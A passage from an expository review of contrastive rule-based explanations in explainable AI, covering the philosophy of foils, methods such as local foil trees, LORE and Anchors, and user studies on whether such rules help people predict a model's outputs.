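# Contrastive rule-based explanations and whether they help people predict a model in new situations

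## What a contrastive rule says, and what it means to predict a model

A contrastive rule-based explanation is a short statement of the condition that made a machine-learning model give one output instead of another. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to their users. A trained model learns its behaviour from data rather than from written instructions, and people usually cannot work out that behaviour from its internal numbers. An explanation gives users something they can read, but it may not enable them to predict what the model will do next, so that needs checking.

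Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, give a convenient example. A person with type 1 diabetes has to take insulin before a meal, and the right dose varies with circumstances such as exercise, sleep and the weather. A decision support system advises a lower dose than usual. The user wants to know why, and reads that the temperature is below 10 degrees; above 30 degrees, the system would have advised a normal dose. (This is only an illustration. The system in their experiments follows other thresholds.)

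The lower dose, which the system advised, is the *fact*. The normal dose, the alternative output that the explanation compares it with, is the *foil*. Temperature is the *decisive factor*, the input feature that settled the output in this case. The explanation consists of two *rules*, one for the fact and one for the foil, each of the form "if these conditions hold, the model gives this output". The model's decision boundary, where the advice switches, lies somewhere between the two. The rules don't give its exact location, so a reader can't tell from them what the system advises at 20 degrees.

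The explanation is also *local*, because it concerns one output. A *global* explanation describes the model over all its inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, from knowing the patterns that hold in general. A local rule explains a single case, but its wording sounds general. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) chose global explanations for their user studies, reasoning that people tend to apply the same rules broadly and do not form a new one for each instance. If so, readers will apply a local rule to other cases whether or not it holds there.

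### Why researchers expected contrast to help

The expectation comes largely from philosophy. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from a causal model of explanation, on which we explain a phenomenon by giving its cause. Understanding why something happened is then ordinary knowledge of its causal history, added to the knowledge that it happened, rather than a special mental state. But any event has a great many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person who asks.

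In *Making a Difference*, a later paper, Lipton uses a famine in India to show that the foil determines which cause of an event is worth citing. A drought and the government's failure to stock food both caused the famine. The drought explains why it came this year rather than in other years, while the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

Lipton picks the cause using his Difference Condition, which Miller (2017) quotes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton tests this on the philosopher David Lewis's trip to Monash rather than Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford did not also invite him. Lewis's own account required only that the cause of going to Monash would not have been a cause of going to Oxford. Lipton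 rejects that account because it counts the Monash invitation as an explanation even when both universities sent one.

Lipton also explains what a foil adds to a question. On his view, asking why something happened without naming a foil often means asking how things would have been different beforehand if it had not happened, and there are usually too many ways for a thing not to happen. Naming a foil narrows these down and holds fixed every circumstance that the fact and the foil share. A single difference is then enough to account for the outcome, which Lipton calls "sufficiency on the cheap". His practical example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would list many causes that the engine also needs to run, and an owner who removed one of those might only disable the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more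 likely to lead to the fault.

Miller brought this body of work to explainable AI in a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. One of his main findings is that people's "why" questions are contrastive even when they leave the foil unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is a reason to do either. For machines, he gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". Without the foil, the explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

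The most obvious benefit of contrastive explanations is that they are shorter, and Miller thinks complete explanations put too great a cognitive burden on people. He adds that people who name a foil also show which part of the model they do not understand. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses a hiring decision to illustrate how these explanations can be shorter. A candidate's application is one cause of a firm's decision to hire her, but it would also be one cause of a decision not to hire her, so an answer to "why hire rather than reject?" can leave it out. The paper also warns that when an explanation leaves its foil unstated, the reader may assume a different one.

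According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber object that some such questions are not contrastive and concern a plain fact with no foil. People ask these out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer follows an unbroken causal chain. Someone who wants to learn how the insulin system works in general seems closer to this kind of questioner than to someone surprised by a single piece of advice.

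In Miller's usage, a foil is an alternative *outcome*, while a counterfactual is a hypothetical case in which the *cause* was absent. Writers often confuse the two. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly distinguishes explanations that clarify the difference between two outcomes from explanations that look for a minimal change of input leading to a different outcome. This distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outputs than when there are several. The insulin explanation includes both a foil (another dose) and a counterfactual (a temperature that would have produced that dose).

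There were good reasons to expect contrast to help someone who asks about one output, but they apply less well to prediction. A contrastive answer is short because it omits whatever the fact and the foil have in common, and Lipton counts it as an advantage that the questioner need not know what those common circumstances are. This is a drawback for someone who has to predict the next case, because those circumstances may be different there. For example, if the insulin system also raises the dose after a short night, a reader who knows only the temperature rule cannot work out the advice for a cold day after four hours of sleep. Lipton notes that real cases seldom contain only one causal difference, and he leaves open what an explanation needs when several differences have opposing effects.

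### Predicting a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two tests of how well a person understands a model. In *forward simulation*, the person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. They specify that the true answer does not matter, so a participant who predicts a harmful dose passes if that is what the insulin system will recommend. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and says what must change for the model to give another output.

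Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants of the counterfactual task, and researchers have used them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows people an altered input and asks what the model will do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task in the same way, as prediction for a perturbed input after the person has seen the original input, output and explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues stay closer to the 2017 wording and have participants make the change themselves. In symbols, let *f* be the model and *x* the input:

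- In forward simulation, the person succeeds if their answer equals *f*(*x*).
- In counterfactual simulation by prediction, the experimenter supplies an altered input *x*′, and the person succeeds if their answer equals *f*(*x*′).
- In counterfactual simulation by editing, the person chooses *x*′, and succeeds if *f*(*x*′) is the output that the task asked for. Bin Rawshan and colleagues use a model with two possible outputs and let people change one attribute only, so any *x*′ that flips the output will do.

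A contrastive rule already answers one counterfactual question. A user who has just read that the system would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees can say what would have to change, but this shows only that they can repeat the rule. Van der Waa and colleagues set a harder standard, *system understanding*, by which they mean a user's ability to know how the system behaves in a novel situation, and why.

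"Novel" can mean several things here, and the difference matters for what one can fairly ask of a rule.

A *covered case* is one that the person has not seen but that meets the rule's conditions. If it is 5 degrees next Tuesday, for example, the rule applies and the person predicts a lower dose. The prediction may still be wrong, as in the example of the short night, because a rule can hold in most of the cases it covers but not all. The next section discusses precision and coverage, the usual measures of this.

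An *uncovered case* meets none of the stated conditions, like the day at 20 degrees, so the explanation implies no prediction for it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) studies explanations that language models write for their own answers. It calls an altered case "unsimulatable" if the explanation entails no output for it, and excludes such cases when scoring how often people's predictions match the model. One difficulty it raises is that people generalise with their own common sense, which may differ from the model's. Excluding uncovered cases is sensible for a measurement, but a patient on a mild day will still have to guess.

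An *unfamiliar case* involves factors that the explanation didn't mention, or comes from a domain the reader knows nothing about. For example, the insulin user may have to account for planned alcohol intake, or may be looking at a system that sorts mushrooms. Background knowledge can help someone guess about insulin on a mild day, but it is of little use in these cases. Some experimenters create this condition deliberately to isolate what the explanation contributes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used artificial time series for which participants had neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition.

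The definition of system understanding also includes both "how" and "why", which in practice involve three separate abilities. The first is *naming the decisive factor*, such as the temperature. The second is *predicting the output*, for example that the system will advise a lower dose at 5 degrees. The third is *stating the reason*, which at a minimum means giving the rule correctly. In a fuller sense, it means giving the *rationale*, which is why the rule holds and how it combines with the model's other rules. For the insulin system, this would include why cold weather calls for less insulin, and whether the system advises a higher or lower dose when cold and lack of sleep have opposite effects.

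A person can have one of these abilities without the others. They may remember that temperature mattered but forget the threshold, or forget on which side of it the dose goes down. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore asked participants what the system would advise in each new situation and then which factor would decide it, and scores on the two questions did not rise and fall together. People can also predict well from a mistaken theory. Baer and colleagues had 200 participants predict the decisions of a simulated classifier from highlighted stretches of a time series, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. That finding was exploratory, and the explanations were highlights rather than rules, so it shows that people can predict a model accurately while describing it wrongly, but not how often this happens with readers of rules.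 Baer and colleagues treat each ability as evidence of understanding but none as the whole of it. That seems right, though a user who needs to know what the system will do tomorrow needs prediction most, and the other two abilities mainly as a means to it.

Researchers disagree about what people need in order to predict new cases from a contrastive rule. One view, which was van der Waa and colleagues' hypothesis before their experiments, is that stated rules are enough, because a reader who knows the decisive factor and its thresholds can apply them to new situations. A second view is that the rule leaves out its rationale, and people cannot extend it beyond the case it came from without knowing why it holds and how it combines with other rules. A third is that the reader's memory and the form of the rules limit prediction, since a person may follow a rule while reading it but be unable to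 recall or apply it afterwards.

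## How contrastive rules are extracted from a trained model

A trained model usually has no written rules, so researchers feed it many inputs, record its outputs, and look for a simple description of the pattern. That description is often a *decision tree*, which sorts cases by one condition after another until each case reaches an endpoint, or *leaf*, with an output attached. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule. Researchers call a tree that stands in for a more complex model a *surrogate*. Its rules describe the surrogate exactly, but they describe the original model only where the two agree. Fidelity measures how closely they agree.

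Local foil trees, LORE and Anchors, all from 2018, use such queries in different ways. A 2026 survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still presents LORE and Anchors as ways to generate local rules.

### Local foil trees

The most direct way to get a contrastive rule is to train a tree on the contrast itself, as van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues did in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018). Their method has eight steps:

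1. Record the model's output for the case (the fact).
2. Fix the foil, which either the user names or the method supplies.
3. Collect sample cases, from existing data or by random generation, and label them with the model's outputs.
4. Fit a decision tree that separates the foil from every other output, giving samples more weight the more they resemble the case.
5. Find the leaf that the case falls into (the fact-leaf).
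6. Find the nearest leaf that predicts the foil (the foil-leaf), counting the conditions between the two.
7. Delete the conditions that both paths share, and merge any remaining ones that concern the same feature.
8. Turn what is left into a sentence.

In the insulin example, a user who has slept eight hours asks on a cold day why the dose is lower rather than normal. With invented thresholds, the fitted tree might first separate people who slept at least six hours from the rest, then split the rested group at 15 degrees, predicting "normal" above that temperature and "not normal" below it. The paths to both predictions contain the sleep condition, so step 7 deletes it. The user reads only that the temperature should be above 15 degrees for a normal dose.

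The sentence is short, but it leaves out the condition that it applies only to people who slept at least six hours. Omitting such conditions is the usual drawback of contrastive answers for prediction.

The nearest foil-leaf gives the shortest explanation, but it may contain only a few cases or classify them badly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest searching for a more accurate leaf, even if it is further away, but left this for future work. The resulting explanations would be longer and hold more generally, so they would probably be better for someone who has to predict new cases.

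The method is also asymmetric. It answers "Why lower rather than normal?" using a tree that identifies normal doses, and the reverse question using a tree that identifies lower doses, so the two answers may cite different conditions.

The 2018 tests involved no users and covered three standard datasets (flowers, diabetes and heart disease) and four types of model. Explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, although the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. Mean fidelity was 0.93, measured as an F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's foil labels that match the model with the share of the model's foil outputs that the tree also labels as foil. For three of the four diabetes models, the average explanation had fewer than one condition because in some cases the method found no difference between fact and foil.

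### LORE and later tree-based methods

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, put more effort into the sample. Their method, LORE, works for models with two possible outputs and generates artificial cases close to the one that needs explaining. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the case, swaps feature values between them, changes some values at random, and keeps the variants that score best. With *d* as a distance between 0 and 1, a variant *z* of the case *x* scores

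1[*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − 1[*z* = *x*]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score rewards variants that resemble the case and receive the same output, and penalises exact copies. A second run rewards variants that receive the *other* output. The two runs produce halves of equal size, 1,000 cases in all in the main experiments, and many of them lie near the model's decision boundary.

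LORE then fits a decision tree to these cases. The path that the original case follows gives one factual rule. To find the counterfactual rules, LORE takes every path that leads to the other output, counts the conditions on it that the original case breaks, and keeps the paths with the lowest count.

In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less are refused. Four paths lead to a loan. Two of them require a single change, either an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". The remaining two require two changes, one of which is an age over 25. LORE reports the two paths that require a single change. It can also give a specific altered case, such as the same clerk with an income just above 900.

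Unlike a foil tree, LORE gives whole paths, including the shared conditions, so the applicant can see that the threshold of 900 applies to clerks aged 25 or under. This seems useful for predicting the model, but the applicant has more to read.

However, the counterfactual rules are less reliable than the factual rule. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on income, reoffending and credit data, with three types of model. Among the artificial cases that met the factual rule, the surrogate and the model agreed with an F1 score of 0.96. For the counterfactual rules, the score was 0.76. When they built altered cases from the counterfactual rules, the model gave the output that the surrogate predicted only 58.8% of the time. Four simpler ways of generating the sample did worse, at 35% to 50%. This may partly be because the altered cases lie just past a threshold, where a small error in the surrogate's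 boundary can make its prediction wrong. An applicant who follows a counterfactual rule would end up in the same place. Guidotti and colleagues also tested without users, and they leave experiments on human comprehension to future work.

Later methods keep the surrogate tree but use it in new ways. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) starts from real training cases for which the surrogate predicts the opposite output and ranks them by similarity to the case being explained. It picks the rules that require the fewest changed conditions and shows them with the matching training cases, so the reader gets a real example as well as a threshold.

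*ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) translates the tree into linear inequalities that users can query and add to. A user can enter background knowledge, such as that age cannot go down, and the contrastive rules will be consistent with it. LORE has no such option, and Guidotti and colleagues concede that some of the changes it counts as small are impossible to make. A ReasonX user can also leave part of a case unspecified. In State and colleagues' example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid when the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 degrees, ReasonX returns the rule that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. This rule covers a range of cases, including many the user has never seen.

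Contrastive rules are still fairly unusual. State and colleagues compare 17 explanation tools for tabular data, and only four output such rules: ReasonX, LORE, LIMEtree and T-CREx. Ten of the others give only altered examples.

*Why this and not that?* (2025), partly inspired by Lipton, defines an answer to "why P but not Q?" in formal logic, with one formula for what the two sides have in common and separate formulas for what differs. The definition has a local and a global version. Keeping the common part as a separate formula would address the problem with step 7 of the foil tree, if the user sees that formula.

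### Choosing the foil

The foil is obvious when a model has only two outputs, but someone has to choose it when there are more. "Anything but the fact" is too broad, because a reason that explains the fact against one foil may not explain it against another, as with Elizabeth and the door. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this choice as non-trivial for classifiers. According to Miller, people are good at inferring a foil that the questioner leaves out, even though no single foil is certain to be right.

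Foil trees use the model's second most likely output as the default foil. This is easy to compute, but it reflects which outputs the model has trouble distinguishing, and the user may have expected a different one. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using feedback to learn which foil a user means. Their software page, *Contrastive and counterfactual explanations for machine learning (ML)*, also lists foils for models that output a number. For example, a student might ask why the predicted grade is 6.5 rather than higher. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) covers systems that reach conclusions by setting arguments against each other. It derives the foil from the fact, assuming a foil exists.

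Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, try to predict what the user expected. They work with home automation, where people write the rules themselves, so there is nothing to extract and the only problem is to guess which rule the user thought would fire. They distinguish three situations. If an error occurred, the foil is the action of the last rule that fired before it. If the system did something unexpected, or did nothing, the method scores every candidate rule on up to four points:

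- how many conditions it shares with the rule that fired, as a proportion of all the conditions in the two rules (this score drops out if no rule fired);
- whether the user wrote the rule;
- how often the rule has fired;
- how often the system has explained it to the user before.

The standard ranking procedure TOPSIS then compares each candidate with an imaginary best rule, which has the top score on every criterion, and an imaginary worst one. The candidate whose distance from the best rule is smallest relative to its distance from the worst supplies the foil.

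In one test, Alice leaves a meeting and wonders why the status light at the door is still orange. Her own rule, which turns the light green when the room is empty, scores 0.83, ahead of a rule that turns off the lights in the evening (0.45) and a colleague's rule that turns them blue if rain is expected at lunchtime (0.36). She receives the explanation that the light is orange instead of green because the system detected people in the room.

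When her colleague Bob asks about the same orange light on a rainy day, the method picks blue as the foil but gives him the same reason it gave Alice, since the template always cites the conditions of the rule that fired. That reason works for Alice because an occupied room also explains why the light isn't green. The rule for blue, however, doesn't depend on whether the room is occupied. If rain was in the forecast, the conditions of both rules held, and Bob still doesn't know why the light is orange rather than blue. The method therefore has to base its answer on the foil as well as predict the foil correctly. How well it predicts foils is also unclear, because Herbold and colleagues ran only four test cases without users, decided in advance what Alice and Bob expected, and made up some of the scores.

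Comparing two actual cases avoids guessing. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) compares an applicant who qualifies for a loan with one who doesn't and lists how their debts and credit scores differ. The method is meant for engineers who want to adjust the rules' thresholds, and they can pick the comparison themselves.

### Anchors, rules without a foil

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) address a different problem, which is that readers can't tell where a local explanation applies. Their earlier method, LIME, explains a model's output for one case by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs on similar cases and showing the weight of each feature. A reader who sees that the word "not" pushed the model towards "positive" in one film review may wrongly expect it to do the same in another.

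An anchor is a rule that is sufficient, with high probability, to hold the output in place. If a review contains both "not" and "bad", for example, the model will almost always label it positive, whatever the other words are. Let *x* be the case, *A* a rule whose conditions *x* meets, and *z* a random draw from a distribution *D* of altered cases. Then:

- precision: prec(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) given that *z* meets *A*)
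- coverage: cov(*A*) = P(*z* meets *A*)

The algorithm looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those for which P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. With these values, a rule must have at least a 95% probability of reaching 95% precision, because the algorithm can only estimate precision from samples.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every case, and adds conditions one at a time from the features of *x*. To estimate a candidate's precision, it samples altered cases that meet the candidate's conditions and queries the model on them. Since each query takes time, a *bandit* algorithm (a method for dividing trials among competing options) concentrates the queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. The search keeps the ten best candidates at each round and extends all of them, so an early mistake is less likely to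 ruin the result. It drops any candidate with lower coverage than the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only reduce coverage.

An anchor has no foil. The "not bad" rule gives a condition under which the model's output is positive, but not what would have made it negative, and it implies nothing about inputs that lack either word. Guidotti and colleagues note that the approach does not clearly extend to counterfactuals. One could compute a second anchor for a case that received the foil, but the two rules wouldn't necessarily differ in as few conditions as possible.

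Some anchors are also very narrow. An income model gave one man a probability of only 0.57 of earning above $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve features. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case is close to the boundary. Anchors can also vary from run to run. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times each on the same cases and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). On the credit data, with one type of model, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32. Although they were testing their own method, LORE, against a competitor, getting different reasons for the same case is a problem for users whichever method is better.

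Precision also depends on *D*. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the anchor's features fixed and take the rest from real records. Guidotti and colleagues calculate precision on LORE's artificial neighbours. Either figure may differ from the precision on the cases a reader sees next.

### What precision and coverage are worth to a reader

Suppose a system with two possible outputs decides 200 cases. A rule's conditions hold in 40 of them, and in 38 of those 40 the system gives the output that the rule states. The precision is 38/40, or 95%, and the coverage is 40/200, or 20%. A reader who applies the rule where it holds and tosses a coin everywhere else can expect to get 38 + 80 = 118 cases right:

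0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

So a rule that is 95% precise raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 59%. Perfect precision would add only one more point. Coverage matters much more, as the second column of the table shows.

| Coverage (precision 95%) | Guesses outside the rule | Extends the rule; it holds in 30% of other cases | Extends the rule; it holds in 70% of other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
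| 5% | 52% | 33% | 71% |
| 20% | 59% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 63% | 83% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% | 90% |

The last two columns are for readers who predict the rule's output everywhere, including where its conditions don't hold. Their score depends on how often the model happens to give that output in the uncovered cases. If it does so in 30% of them, a reader with a 95% precise rule scores 43%, which is worse than tossing a coin for all 200. If it does so in 70%, the same mistake gives a score of 75%. Readers who take the rule to mean "if and only if" predict the *other* output wherever the conditions fail, and they score 75% in the first situation and 43% in the second. Readers can't tell from the rule which situation they are in.

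A foil rule could help here because it covers cases that the factual rule does not. If it applied to another 30% of cases with 75% precision, the reader would score 0.19 + 0.225 + 0.25, or about 67%. That would be a useful gain even though the foil rule is far less precise than the factual one.

Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations suggest that 20% coverage is somewhat optimistic. On income, reoffending and loan data, single anchors had an average precision of 93% to 99.7% and an average coverage of 1% to 29%. Someone who used one anchor where it applied and tossed a coin for the remaining cases would predict roughly 50% to 64% of all cases correctly. Showing several anchors helps if they overlap as little as possible. With ten such anchors, coverage reached about 50% in one example, which corresponds to the 73% in the table.

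In the same simulations, an imaginary user who applied a LIME formula to every case was right 66% to 81% of the time, more often than the coin-tossing reader of a single anchor would be on any of the datasets. This doesn't show that LIME is better for people, since the imaginary user makes no arithmetic errors. Ribeiro and colleagues would also object to the scoring. They argue that people who are often confident and wrong can hardly claim to understand a model, so the measure should be precision on the cases where someone is willing to predict. Participants in their user study could therefore answer "I don't know", but the insulin patient doesn't have that option on a day the rule doesn't cover.

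### Comparing rule sets without users

Computational comparisons involve no human readers. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) trained neural networks on 15 datasets, extracted global rule sets from the networks with five methods, and scored the rule sets on eight measures. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules and the model agree. Completeness is the share of cases that at least one rule covers, or coverage for the whole set. Correctness is agreement with the true answers, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to predict the model, including its mistakes. The other five measures are the number of rules, their average length, how much they overlap, how many of the possible outputs they predict, and how well they withstand small changes to the input.

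Their results for one dataset, which concerns whether people earn more than $50,000, show how far apart the methods can be:

| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 98% | 1,152 | 16.5 |
| TREPAN | 90% | 9 | 4.6 |
| RxREN | 70% | 4 | 1.0 |
| REFNE | 48% | 822 | 2.0 |
| RxNCM | 30% | 2 | 1.0 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, but on one of them it needed 150,534 rules. TREPAN never produced more than nine rules, partly because Vilone and Longo limited the size of its trees. Its fidelity ranged from 15% to 99%. A statistical test found no evidence on 14 of the datasets that any method ranked consistently above or below the others. On the remaining dataset, it found weak evidence that REFNE was worse.

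Vilone and Longo kept people out of the evaluation to make it objective, and they leave the link between their measures and human judgement to future work. Rule length often stands in for that judgement. The 2018 foil-tree tests used it as a proxy for comprehensibility, and REFNE's designers allowed at most three conditions per rule because they considered longer rules unintelligible. These assumptions are plausible, but counting conditions can't show whether a person would predict the income model better from TREPAN's nine rules or from RxREN's four.

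## The case that stated rules let people predict a model

Someone who learns a model's behaviour from examples has to guess which features mattered. Suppose a diabetes patient notices that the insulin system advised lower doses on three cold, wet Sundays. The cause might be the cold, the rain or the day of the week, and a fourth such Sunday wouldn't show which. A rule with a temperature threshold would show the patient that the cold was the cause and how cold it has to be for the system to advise a lower dose. The main reason for thinking that stated rules are enough is that whoever extracted the rule has already found the pattern, so the reader only has to apply it.

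Feature weights also show which features mattered, but the reader has to add them up to predict the output, whereas with a rule the reader only has to check whether its conditions hold. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* includes a LIME explanation of a film review that a model labelled negative. It gives weights for five words: "look" (0.15), "best" (0.10), "teenagers" (−0.08), "they" (−0.12) and "cynical" (−0.18). Added to a baseline of 0.54, they come to 0.41. The reader then has to predict the model's output for a version of the review in which "crass" replaces "cynical" and another word changes too. Removing the −0.18 brings the total to 0.59, which points to a positive label unless "crass" has a negative weight of its own, and the explanation doesn't give a weight for "crass".

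The reader also learns from that check whether the rule applies at all, which is unclear from LIME's weights. So the reader can decline to predict cases the anchor doesn't cover instead of getting them wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues claim that anchors communicate a model's behaviour in a way that "virtually guarantees correct understanding". On this view, a contrastive rule should work even better because it adds a rule for the foil.

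### Expert systems and "why not" questions

Expert systems offered rule-based explanations in the 1970s and 1980s, before there were methods for extracting such explanations from trained models. These systems reached conclusions using rules that engineers had elicited from human experts. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the early explanations as fairly direct restatements of the hand-coded rules, which made them unlikely to misrepresent the system. Some systems also took contrastive questions. Users of the medical system MYCIN could ask "Why didn't you conclude Y?", and the Digitalis Advisor could describe how its recommendations changed when it received new information.

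By the early 1980s, researchers thought it inadequate to explain a system by restating its rules. They complained that the explanations were at the wrong level of detail and that the wording made little sense. Mueller and colleagues expected that systems trained on data would struggle to do even this well, since nobody had written their rules down. The earlier complaints were mostly about how the explanations read, and a user who disliked an explanation might still have been able to predict the system from it.

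Ribeiro and colleagues cite a later experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami's *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), to support the claim that people understand rules better than the alternatives. Lim and colleagues compared explanations of why a system did something with explanations of why it did not do something else, and the "why" explanations worked better.

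This result is a problem for the view that contrast is what makes a rule useful, because the "why not" explanation is the one that names a foil. One possible reason is that people can reuse a "why" answer as it stands. The insulin patient who asks "why lower?" learns to expect a lower dose below 10 degrees. The patient who asks "why not normal?" learns that the temperature was not above 30 degrees, but can't tell whether a temperature above 30 would have been enough for a normal dose. The comparison suggests that a rule for the foil is a poor substitute for the rule behind the fact. It doesn't show that adding a rule for the foil does harm, because the explanation in the insulin example gives both rules.

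### Decision sets and decision lists

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) provides better evidence that people can apply written rules. A *decision set* is a collection of separate if-then rules that a reader can take in any order. A *decision list* chains its rules together with "else if", so each rule applies only to cases that matched none of the earlier ones. In one of the paper's lists for medical diagnosis, the third rule assigns diabetes to patients aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. To apply it, a reader must first exclude anyone who met the first rule (smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness) or the second (people at risk of depression).

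Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list that an algorithm had learned from the same medical records, and answered twelve questions with the rules in view. Ten questions were true-or-false, and the other two required a written description of the patients with a particular disease. In a typical true-or-false question, students had to decide whether they could be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness had lung cancer. With the decision set printed in the paper, the answer is no, because the rule also requires the patient to be 50 or over.

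| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false answer | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions that were correct | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

People who have a well-organised set of rules in front of them make very few mistakes applying the rules. They also notice when a patient meets only some of a rule's conditions, which matters because readers who extend a rule too far can do worse than chance.

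The gap between the columns counts against any simple claim that stated rules are enough. Both models consisted of about the same number of if-then rules (12 and 11), yet most people who read the list could not describe a disease correctly, often because they overlooked the conditions carried over from earlier rules. People seem to read every rule as if it stood alone, even when it depends on earlier ones.

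The experiment has three other limitations as evidence about prediction. The rules *were* the model, so participants did not face the imperfect fidelity of rules extracted from a neural network. There was no group without rules, so the results don't show how much the rules helped. And judging whether some facts are sufficient for a diagnosis is easier than predicting the model's output from all the facts about a patient. The model outputs the most common class when a patient meets no rule, and follows the rule that did better on the training data when a patient meets rules for two different diseases. Together, these procedures decided 14% to 22% of cases across Lakkaraju and colleagues' three datasets. Someone who knows every rule but neither procedure would have to guess in those cases.

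### The Anchors user study

The 2018 user study of anchors is a more direct test, because participants had to predict a complex model's output on inputs they had not seen. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine learning course. For the income and reoffending data, each student first browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations and predicted its output for ten random new cases. They then saw one explanation and predicted ten cases, before seeing a second explanation and predicting ten more. Students who saw anchors for one dataset saw LIME explanations for the other.

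Participants were asked to predict only when they were very confident and to answer "I don't know" otherwise. In the table, "precision" is the share of a participant's predictions that matched the model's output, and "answered" is the share of cases in which the participant made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: answered | Reoffending: precision | Reoffending: answered |
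|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 80% | 83% | 64% |
| One LIME | 68% | 89% | 98% | 55% |
| One anchor | 100% | 43% | 98% | 25% |
| Two LIME | 90% | 79% | 73% | 63% |
| Two anchors | 87% | 62% | 96% | 45% |

Participants who read one anchor were almost never wrong when they made a prediction, but they made far fewer predictions. They also took less time per prediction than participants who read one LIME explanation: 13 seconds compared with 29 on the income data, and 14 compared with 25 on the reoffending data.

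The students also worked with a system that answers questions about pictures, with five possible answers. With one anchor, their precision was 93% for the first picture and 99% for the second, against 58% and 76% with LIME. The results for the first picture illustrate the worry about weights, which apparently made participants more confident without making them more accurate. Without any explanation, they answered 40% of the questions and got 62% of those right. With LIME they answered 72%, but their precision fell slightly, to 58%.

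Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people with anchors knew when to answer "I don't know". That seems broadly right, though participants answered more often than a typical anchor would justify. In the paper's simulations, a single anchor covered only 8% to 11% of the income cases on average, while participants answered 43%. Either they saw unusually broad anchors, or they correctly answered cases the rule didn't cover, perhaps using the ten examples or their own ideas about who earns a high income. If they did the latter, the rule explains only part of their accuracy.

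The comparison with no explanation is also weaker than the comparison with LIME, because the round without explanations always came first and participants had some practice by the time they read a rule.

### Hase and Bansal's test

Hase and Bansal argued in 2020 that earlier simulation tests had not isolated the effect of the explanations. If participants predict the same case that the explanation covers, the explanation may reveal the answer, as when LIME displays the model's predicted probability. If the test cases are random, participants can do well by guessing the correct answer, since a good model is usually right. If participants may abstain, the score favours narrow rules.

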